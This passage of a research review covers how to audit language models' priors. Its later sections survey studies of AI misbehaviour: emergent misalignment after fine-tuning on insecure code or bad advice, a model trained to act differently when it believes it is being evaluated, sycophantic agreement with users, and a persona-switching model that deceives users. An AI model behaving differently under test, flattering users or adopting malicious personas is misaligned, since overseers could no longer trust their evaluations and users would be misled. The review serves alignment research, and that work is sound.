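| Multiply 100 by 7/5 and add 31 | 171 | 212 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) |

An auditor should therefore record which wrong answer the model gives. McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare tasks mainly by accuracy, so their results don't show how often a model did the common task instead and how often it attempted the rare task but made mistakes.

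In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same team tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers). Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but partly because the tasks were too easy for it. When sorting was made harder by using only words that began with "i", o1-preview again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more reasoning tokens to join the second letters of words than the first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% and 100%). An auditor testing a strong model may therefore need harder versions of the tasks or a measure of effort to see any effect.

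### A preference for certain answers

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied the output prior in the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B. The model counted repeated letters, decoded shift ciphers and formed acronyms from the first letters of words. In the counting task, the correct answers were spread evenly from 1 to 100, but the model never gave most of these numbers, so it scored 0% on them. It did well on common numbers such as multiples of ten. In one cipher, it correctly worked out the letters i-n-f-i-d-e-l one by one, then wrote "infield".

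The researchers tried two remedies: adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on 2,000 to 8,000 examples. No answer token in the test appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising answers. For example, it had to recognise a list of 43 letters without having seen 43 as an answer during fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

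| Version | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuned throughout | 37.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Fine-tuned in the best single layer | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

The extra sentence contains no information about the answer, so the original model must have been able to count and form acronyms better than its answers suggested. The sentence may weaken the prior, or it may just encourage more careful work. It helped least with ciphers, where the prompt already included an instruction to decode letter by letter.

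After fine-tuning, the peaks at multiples of ten disappeared and accuracy fell as the lists got longer, as expected if errors now depended on difficulty. Fine-tuning helped less with multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters, tasks in which every correct answer is rare. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly removed the influence of the prior. This is plausible, but multiplication may also be harder to learn from a few thousand examples.

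A prior over tasks can't explain the original counting errors. The instruction is the same for 29 letters as for 30, so the model gives each possible task the same weight in both cases, yet it tends to succeed only on the round number. It had evidently recognised the task and preferred some answers to others. An auditor can detect this preference among outputs by varying the answer within one task. To study the task prior separately, the auditor can compare tasks that have the same answer, such as decoding one message from two ciphers. This removes the effect of the output preference, although the tasks may still differ in difficulty.

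Zhang and colleagues also measured the output prior directly, by asking the model to guess a decoded word before showing it the coded text. They compared these preferences with the provisional answers in each layer of the network. Most layers matched the prior on either nearly every question or almost none.

Simple changes to the network's activations didn't remove the preference. Steering along a direction that earlier work had linked to reliance on prior knowledge left accuracy at 9.5% for counting and 3.9% for acronyms. Removing a direction that represents word frequency gave accuracies of 19.8% and 6.7%. The output prior is therefore probably more than a general bias towards frequent words.

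### Rare tasks and the number of examples

Reversed labels are the usual test of whether rarer tasks need more examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), each prompt contained 16 examples per label, and the researchers scored answers against the labels' ordinary meanings. When they reversed every label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. Smaller models stayed near or above chance, so they didn't adopt the new meanings.

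Larger models presumably have stronger priors about what "positive" means, but they also learn more from each example, so we can't conclude that small models have the stronger priors. The same researchers separated these factors by replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no ordinary meaning to override. The instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM learned these arbitrary labels better than its base model, PaLM, but followed reversed labels less. We would expect this if instruction tuning had both improved the use of examples and raised the prior odds on the ordinary meanings.

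Further training can undo the second effect. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction-tuned models became much better at following reversed labels after fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary labels, although the fine-tuning data contained no reversed labels.

Newer small models don't fit a simple size threshold for learning reversed labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned them. Krishna Kumar's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also show that accuracy without examples is a poor guide to how firmly a model holds to the labels' ordinary meanings. Without examples, the model was much less accurate at judging whether one sentence implies another (61%) than at classifying film reviews. Yet after eight relabeled examples, it followed the new labels on only 27% of the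 sentence pairs, compared with about half of the reviews. The rule for sentence pairs rotated three labels instead of swapping two, so it may have been rarer in training, harder to infer from eight examples, or both.

The most recent evidence comes from Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images as well as text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that more examples made these models more accurate when an image conflicted with the answer they would usually give. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. But accuracy also rose in a comparison with no prior to override, so some of the improvement came from learning the task or the answer format.

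These studies support the direction of the predicted effect but not its size. The number of examples needed depends on both the prior and how much the model learns from each example, as do the switching points in learning curves. A proper test would measure the prior odds separately, then predict how many extra examples each rare task needs.

### The nearest familiar task

Small networks trained on coin flips allow a cleaner test of what happens when a task has no prior weight. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) treated a prompt as a string of flips that prepares a predictor for a target coin. The study tried every string of up to 15 flips on exact Bayesian predictors and on trained networks to find the one that gave the lowest log loss on later flips.

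In one experiment, the training sequences came from two equally common coins, which landed heads with probability 0.2 and 0.7. The best ten-flip prompt for getting predictions for the 0.7 coin is ten heads, which multiplies the odds on that coin by about 276,000. Seven heads and three tails, which match the coin's bias, multiply the odds by only about 340. Ten heads would baffle someone who didn't know the training mixture, but it can't make the ideal predictor expect a coin that always lands heads, because the predictor's prior contains no such coin.

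Wenliang and colleagues tested a coin with a bias of 0.6, which was not in the training mixture; the closest coin that was had a bias of 0.7. They fixed the maximum prompt length and increased the number of flips to predict. The best prompt for the ideal predictor changed length with no obvious pattern before settling on all heads, which makes the predictor predict as if the target were the 0.7 coin.

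When there is little to predict, a mixture of the two coins can work better. For a single flip of the 0.6 coin, the best prompt of up to ten flips has five heads and five tails. It puts a weight of 0.80 on the 0.7 coin and 0.20 on the 0.2 coin, which gives a forecast of 0.598. For a long run of flips, a prompt of ten heads is better, because the 0.2 coin predicts the whole run very poorly and any weight on it is wasted. A task with no prior weight can therefore look well covered in a test of one short answer.

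When the training mixture covers all biases evenly (a uniform prior), the best prompts look more natural. They contain roughly the same share of heads as the target coin, provided that the prompt and the sequence to predict are both long enough. With a Beta(1, 2) prior, which favours tails, the prompt needs extra heads. For example, if the target coin has a 0.7 probability of heads, a ten-flip prompt with eight heads gives a predicted probability of 0.69 for the next flip, while one with seven heads gives only 0.62.

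Even demonstrations by an expert may not be the best prompts for getting expert behaviour. Wenliang and colleagues trained networks on the choices of players with different levels of skill in a two-armed bandit, then prompted the networks with eight choices and their rewards. Demonstrations by the most skilled player led to lower rewards than the best prompts, which contained little exploration and mostly repeated the choice that gave more reward. This is probably because an expert's early exploration looks like random play, so it is weak evidence of skill.

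Strange prompts that work well on language models may similarly rule out competing tasks faster than a plain description does, even if they don't resemble the intended task. Wenliang and colleagues also tested prompts for generating film reviews with GPT-2 and Gemma 3, and found that the best prompt didn't always express the same sentiment as the reviews it was meant to produce. However, they warn that results from coins are hard to extrapolate to language models, whose training distribution is unknown.

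### When a model solves the usual problem instead

An auditor can rarely establish that a task has no prior weight in a language model. Its absence from the training data isn't enough to show this, because small regression networks solved tasks outside their training set. The auditor can, however, observe whether the model replaces an unusual task with a familiar one, much as base models ignored a coin's stated bias.

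*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested language models on familiar tasks with one assumption changed, such as running Python code as if it numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. The models did substantially worse on the changed versions, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check that it had understood the new assumption, so misreading the instruction doesn't explain most of its errors. Accuracy was generally above chance, which suggests the models could partly apply the new assumptions.

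*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found similar drops in two models trained by reinforcement learning. When questions introduced rules that contradicted known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes this to the models repeating known facts instead of applying the new rule.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, give the clearest examples of replacement. They changed the conditions of 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. In a puzzle based on the Fibonacci sequence, the rabbits were "permanently infertile", but a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and applied the usual formula. In another case, the prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model treated this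 as a typo. A Bayesian learner would respond the same way if its prior made a mistake in the prompt more likely than an unusual request.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on altered puzzles, with reasoning off and on.

| Model | AIME, off | AIME, on | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
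| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 52.8 |

Reasoning hurt the Qwen models badly but made almost no difference to Gemini on the puzzles. To see whether the errors came from familiar solutions, Jang and colleagues measured the share of paragraphs in each answer that resembled the solution to the original problem more than the solution to the altered one. Once this share exceeded about 40%, accuracy dropped sharply. In wrong answers, the share tended to increase as the reasoning went on.

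Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered it on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. Reasoning therefore seems to help the model carry out the familiar solution even when that solution is wrong. Adding a note that the problem contained no typos raised accuracy to between 36% and 43%, though the margins of error were six to eight points.

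Other tests give the opposite result. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,012 requests that go against habits learned in post-training, such as giving advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, or deliberately answering a simple question wrong. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% on the English requests, compared with 40.3% for the ordinary version. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), three reasoning models scored above 26% when counting pieces on altered chess boards, while two other models scored below 10%.

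One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model notice an unusual request and check its answer, but also gives it more chances to follow a well-known solution when one exists. The altered mathematics problems and puzzles all have such a solution, while a request for plain paragraphs doesn't. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

The best models still had trouble with unusual instructions in September 2025. On the English part of Inverse IFEval, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, GPT-5 73.7% and Claude 4 Opus 67.2%. The leading models of late 2026 may do much better, but none of these studies includes them. The prior may not have caused every failure, since some requests may be hard, and a model may avoid giving a false answer because its training rewarded accuracy.

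### What would count as a successful forecast

To be convincing, a forecast of a model's errors has to be made before the test, because it is easy to find a familiar task or a common phrase that explains the errors afterward. The forecast should also cover instructions that the auditor did not use to recover the prior, and predict errors better than a baseline based only on how difficult each task is and how common the relevant words are.

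Suppose an auditor uses ambiguous examples to estimate a model's prior over ways of forming acronyms. For a new instruction to join second letters, the auditor forecasts that the model will follow it 60% of the time, join the first letters 30% of the time and make some other error 10% of the time. A baseline based on task difficulty might also forecast 60% correct answers, but assign only 5% to joining first letters and 35% to other errors. If the results of 100 trials match the auditor's forecast exactly, the forecast's log loss is about 0.6 bits per answer lower than the baseline's. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would not distinguish the two forecasts, because both predict the same accuracy.

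For the difficulty baseline, the auditor could measure how well the model performs each task after many clear examples. For the frequency baseline, the auditor could use a smaller language model to score how probable each answer is as text, and count mentions of each task in a text collection. The auditor should fit both baselines on one set of instructions and test them on another. Testing on new questions with the same instruction is not enough, because the baseline or the prior could already be fitted to that instruction's peculiarities.

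The most informative instructions are those for which the recovered prior and word frequency give different predictions. For example, paragraphs without bullet points are very common in ordinary text, so a frequency baseline would predict that a model can easily write them, but an assistant trained to format its answers as lists may still find this difficult. Predicting that failure would be much stronger evidence for the recovered prior than predicting another failure on a rare cipher.

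None of the studies discussed so far meets this standard. McCoy and colleagues come close in some respects. They derived their predictions from how models are trained, compared tasks of similar complexity, and controlled for the lengths of inputs and outputs. GPT-4's accuracy on the counting task also correlated more strongly with how common a number is (0.84) than with its size (0.70). But their predictor was the frequency of words and tasks in text, which is the baseline a recovered prior has to beat.

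Zhang and colleagues measured a prior from the model's own behaviour, but they used it to find which layers encode the prior, not to predict responses to new instructions. Wenliang and colleagues already knew the prior, so they could calculate the best prompts exactly. Zhu and Griffiths used a recovered prior to predict new judgements from GPT-4, but these were the same kind of causal judgement they had recovered it from, and a uniform prior predicted them almost as well.

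## Extending the audit to goals and personas

The tasks in the earlier tests, such as decoding a cipher, had answers that an auditor could check. The hidden variable can also be a goal or a persona (a pattern of traits and values that a model shows across many topics), both of which are harder to recover than labelling rules. Suppose an assistant recommends an overpriced phone whose maker pays the assistant's developer a commission. The assistant may be aiming to help the buyer but have misjudged the phone, or it may be aiming for the commission. The difference matters because better reasoning would correct the misjudgement but would make an assistant with the wrong goal pursue it more effectively, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains.

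The list of alternatives is also open-ended. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gave 275 role prompts to Qwen 3 32B and then asked it harmful questions. The roles "angel" and "demon" moved the model's internal state a similar distance from its usual assistant persona, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon. An auditor who listed only "assistant" and "not the assistant" would miss this difference.

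A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when a prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. An auditor should therefore vary how much each prompt looks like a test, because the recovered weights may apply only to prompts that look like tests.

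### One behaviour, many goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot identify a goal. It describes an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a decision procedure p, which turns rewards into actions. The pair fits the agent's behaviour π if p(R) = π. Every reward function fits when paired with some decision procedure, because p can ignore R and output π.

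For example, suppose an assistant agrees with every claim a user makes, true or false. Every pair in the table produces this behaviour.

| Reward | Decision procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 for agreeing, 0 for disagreeing | Choose the highest reward |
| −1 for agreeing, 0 for disagreeing | Choose the lowest reward |
| 0 for everything | Agree, whatever the rewards |
| 1 for an accurate reply, 0 for an inaccurate one | Choose the highest reward, but never contradict the user |
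| −1 for an accurate reply, 0 for an inaccurate one | Choose the lowest reward, but never contradict the user |

The assistant could be trying to please, or it could be trying to be accurate but held back by a habit. Both explanations make the observed behaviour equally likely, so only the auditor's own prior can favour one over the other.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a reward and a decision procedure, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be run to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Pairs like the first three come close to this minimum, since "reward whatever the agent does" takes only a short instruction. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the decision procedure also takes only a short instruction,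 so the last two pairs are about equally complex although their goals are opposite.

These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify many irregular biases.

More observation doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in every situation. With that much knowledge, an auditor could predict the agent without identifying its goal. Real auditors see only some situations, and the goal matters when they predict behavior in the others or when a developer changes the model. For example, if further training removed the habit of never contradicting users, an assistant that aimed at accuracy would start correcting them, while one that aimed to please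 might flatter them in other ways.

### Adding assumptions about rationality

To narrow the choice, the auditor has to assume something about the decision procedure. A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which better actions are more likely but not certain. The log odds of action a over action b are then

β × [R(a) − R(b)],

where β is positive and measures how reliably the agent follows its rewards. If a model gives the accurate answer 80% of the time, this product is log 4, or about 1.39. The assumption rules out the pairs that choose the lowest reward, but not the trade-off between β and the size of the rewards. Doubling β and halving the reward difference leaves the behaviour unchanged, much as a stronger prior can offset a lower evidence weight in the coin forecasts.

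The assumption of noisy rationality fails when errors are systematic, because repeated mistakes then look like preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that models specific errors, such as short-sighted planning, and infers them together with the preferences. An auditor can sometimes measure the errors separately. For the assistant that always agrees, for example, the auditor could present the same false claims without attributing them to the user. If the assistant identifies them as false, ignorance doesn't explain its agreement with the user.

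The auditor would still have to distinguish an aim of pleasing users from a habit of agreeing with them. An assistant with the aim should also please users in other ways, such as by passing on only the search results that support their views. This test assumes that the model follows the same decision procedure in both settings, which is reasonable but doesn't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share some, since they often agree about one another's motives.

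### Two goals that earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, allows a cleaner test because the experimenter sets the reward. Suppose every training level of a video game has a coin at its far right end, and the agent is rewarded for reaching it. An agent that learned "get the coin" and one that learned "run to the right end" would earn the same reward. As with ambiguous examples in a prompt, the experimenter can tell which goal the agent learned only by testing it on a level where the two conflict.

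*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ran tests of this kind on agents trained in Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. In slightly modified games, some agents still played capably but pursued something other than the intended goal. An agent that ran into walls would instead have shown a failure of ability. More varied training levels reduced the problem, as expected if they separate the intended goal from its proxy.

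A few such levels may not be enough, depending on what the training optimises. If the coin lies elsewhere in one level out of 1,000, running to the right end loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training that stops just short of the optimum can leave this goal in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a proxy goal can survive approximate training for average reward, but not training that minimises the worst expected regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward). Running right produces a large regret in the rare levels, so minimising the worst regret rules it out. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training for average reward, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

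An agent's apparent prior over goals therefore depends on both the training objective and how often the training data distinguishes between the goals. Even in this example, the list of goals may be incomplete, because an agent that runs past the coin might be trying to reach the right end, reach the final wall or just move right.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Language models can also learn something much broader than their training examples require. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

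Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers didn't. The effect also appeared when they trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a reward for bad answers. The reward is a number, so o3-mini had no example answers from which to copy a malicious style.

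In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained each of four open-weight models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They then asked the models eight unrelated open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 16.7% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good answers from the same fields, at most 0.4% were, or one answer in 240.

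Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, compared training on secure and insecure code. The table gives average alignment scores, from 0 to 100, on unrelated questions.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

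The secure-code results show why the controls are necessary. About a third of the drop in Qwen3's score also occurred with harmless training data.

Vetter and colleagues cite a study by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow examples in the prompt had a similar effect without training. This version of the effect is the most relevant to an audit of in-context learning. An auditor could vary the number of examples, as in the learning curves for personality questionnaires.

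A narrow persona that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise helpful fits the medical data as well as a broadly malicious one, so something other than the data must favour the broad solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite evidence from Soligo and colleagues that the broad solution is easier to learn, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on unrelated questions at a similar or lower training loss. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are rare, because all the runs may have ended in the same solution.

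### The persona selection account

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation based on a prior over characters. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate the many people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its data. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give the answer it contains.

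Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000:1 in favour of a helpful programmer over a malicious one, and the malicious one is ten times more likely to insert a security flaw without being asked. Three flawed programs make the odds even, and a fourth makes them 10:1 in favour of the malicious one. But if the user asks for flawed programs, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would write them, so the odds stay at 1,000:1.

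The account therefore predicts that explicitly requesting the insecure code during training, a technique called inoculation prompting, will prevent broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues report that it does. This result is some of the best evidence for the account, because the code in the training data stays the same and only what it implies about its author changes.

Research on the models' internals also supports the account. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions taken from early in pretraining could still steer a model after post-training. However, many characters may be relevant.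 Vetter and colleagues found three features in Gemma 2 that each caused a different kind of misalignment, from megalomania to rigid views on gender.

In its strictest form, the account treats fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning on the training examples. This is hard to reconcile with the misalignment rates. With the odds above, 5,400 bad answers should leave almost no weight on the helpful character, yet at most 35% of the answers in Vetter and colleagues' tests were misaligned. The strict form could still fit these rates if a malicious character answers many questions harmlessly, or if much of the weight went to a character who is bad only at medicine. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict form somewhat too strong.

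One of their experiments shows why. The prompt described a coin flip that would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to solve a dice problem or plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it assigned 88% probability to the outcome leading to the dice problem and 1% to the other. Across 50 such prompts, the base model usually stayed near 50%. Pure text prediction would give no reason to favor the assistant's preferred side of the coin. An auditor who read these probabilities as a prior over coins would be measuring a preference between tasks.

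Marks and colleagues also leave open whether personas explain all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. They imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system then deceives its users even though neither character lies. An auditor who considered only personas might wrongly conclude that the model was simulating a dishonest one.

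### Changing what pretraining text describes

If the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining, changing how the training text portrays AI should change the Assistant's behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens. They filtered out most discussion of AI for one model. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action in two-option scenarios when prompted as an AI assistant.

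| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The direction of these effects supports a prior inherited from training text, but their sizes don't fit simple counting. Suppose the model's choices reflected the share of relevant text in which an AI behaves badly. Lowering that share from 45% to 9% would require adding four times as much good text as the existing relevant text. Adding the same amount of bad text instead would raise the share to 89%, but the observed rate was only 51%. The good documents often describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, so they may teach the model how to make these choices as well as what to expect of an AI.

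Tice and colleagues call the tendency they measured an "alignment prior", which they define as a distribution over behaviours for a given persona. In the earlier terminology, this is closer to a prior over outputs than to one over goals. An assistant could choose the safe option because it values safety or because it has learned which answers look acceptable.

The differences partly persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model trained on bad documents also behaved better than the unfiltered one, so a worse starting point doesn't necessarily lead to a worse assistant. Adding good documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

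The timing of the data can matter too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person moral reflections to about 10% of pretraining documents. One model was trained on these reflections throughout pretraining and another only near the end, but both had exactly the same tokens and the same post-training. The model trained on them throughout followed the intended principles more closely and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar dilemmas. Its advantage on the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment to 19 in a larger one.

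If the prior depended only on how often each character appeared, the order of the data would not matter. The result also differs from that of Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit by adding documents late. The two studies used different kinds of text and different tests, so they don't establish when such data works best.

The benefits also shrank when the post-training answers didn't match the persona from pretraining. A character can therefore be common in the training text without becoming the Assistant, so an auditor needs to measure how much weight the model gives a persona in the chat format users see.

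### Explanations without a prior over personas

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from similar examples. The researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the harmful training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance would predict the answer to an individual prompt less well.

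The format of the training data also mattered. Bad advice returned by code caused about half as much misalignment as the same advice given in conversation. This is consistent with generalisation by similarity, since the test questions were conversational. But it doesn't rule out that the model learned a persona, because advice inside a function is weaker evidence of its author's character than advice given directly to a person.

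To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues made models act evil through a system prompt or eight openly evil example answers. Neither method produced the same consistent link between distance and harm, so they concluded that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But they apparently still measured distance from the insecure-code data, which neither prompt contained, so there was little reason to expect a link. For the Olmo model, the evil system prompt gave a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning. Their results count against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but a persona could also be more active in contexts that resemble its training.

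Another possibility is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. Good chemistry answers give a model no reason to infer a malicious character, so forgetting, or some other general effect of fine-tuning, probably contributes. Forgetting can't explain everything, since Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

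Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to portray characters. Costa and Vicente had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. The same character's answers to the same question also became less consistent, though much of this happened with secure code too. If the model can no longer portray distinct characters, an auditor can't describe the change as a shift of weight from one intact persona to another.

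The most useful evidence for prediction comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues' *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. They converted each rate to a position on the bell curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% became −1, 0 and 1. On this scale, the rates in the training field and in another field lay close to a straight line, and the line was largely the same across models. When they predicted a model's rates from a line fitted to the other models, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers.

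The line changed when they trained only some of the layers. For the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to do-it-yourself, the slope was 0.63 with only the first three layers trained and 0.37 with only the last three. If the unsafe rate in medicine rose from 50% to 84%, a do-it-yourself rate that started at 16% would rise to about 36% in the first case and 26% in the second. Two models can thus behave equally badly in the training field but differently elsewhere, so a single weight on an "unsafe persona" can't describe both. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained, which fits a single weight better.

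### What carries over to goals

The method of ambiguous examples carries over best. Goal misgeneralisation experiments use the same logic, and they work if the auditor separately checks that the agent can pursue either goal. They rank the proposed goals in the tested situations. Comparing a model before and after post-training also carries over, as do learning curves and steering for traits that a questionnaire can measure. However, a model's answers about its traits may not match the goals it pursues when it acts, just as stated and implied priors differed in the prediction tasks.

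None of the studies of goals and personas above estimates the prior odds between two goals and then uses them to predict behaviour in new situations. Mukherjee and colleagues predict how far a behaviour spreads, but they first need its rate in the training field. The studies also don't test whether models coherently update the weights they give to personas. An iterated-learning chain over goals would be especially hard to interpret, because the computer would need a rule for how each goal produces actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that this rule can't be inferred from behaviour.

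An auditor could start with a smaller experiment to distinguish between the explanations. Each prompt would contain between zero and 100 pieces of bad medical advice, followed by a question on another subject. If the examples were making a single persona more likely, harmful answers should begin after about the same number of examples in every subject, whereas if similarity were responsible, they should begin after fewer examples in subjects close to medicine. In half of the prompts, the user would explicitly ask for bad medical advice. If the persona explanation is right, this request should largely prevent the spread to other subjects, because the examples would no longer be evidence of a malicious character.
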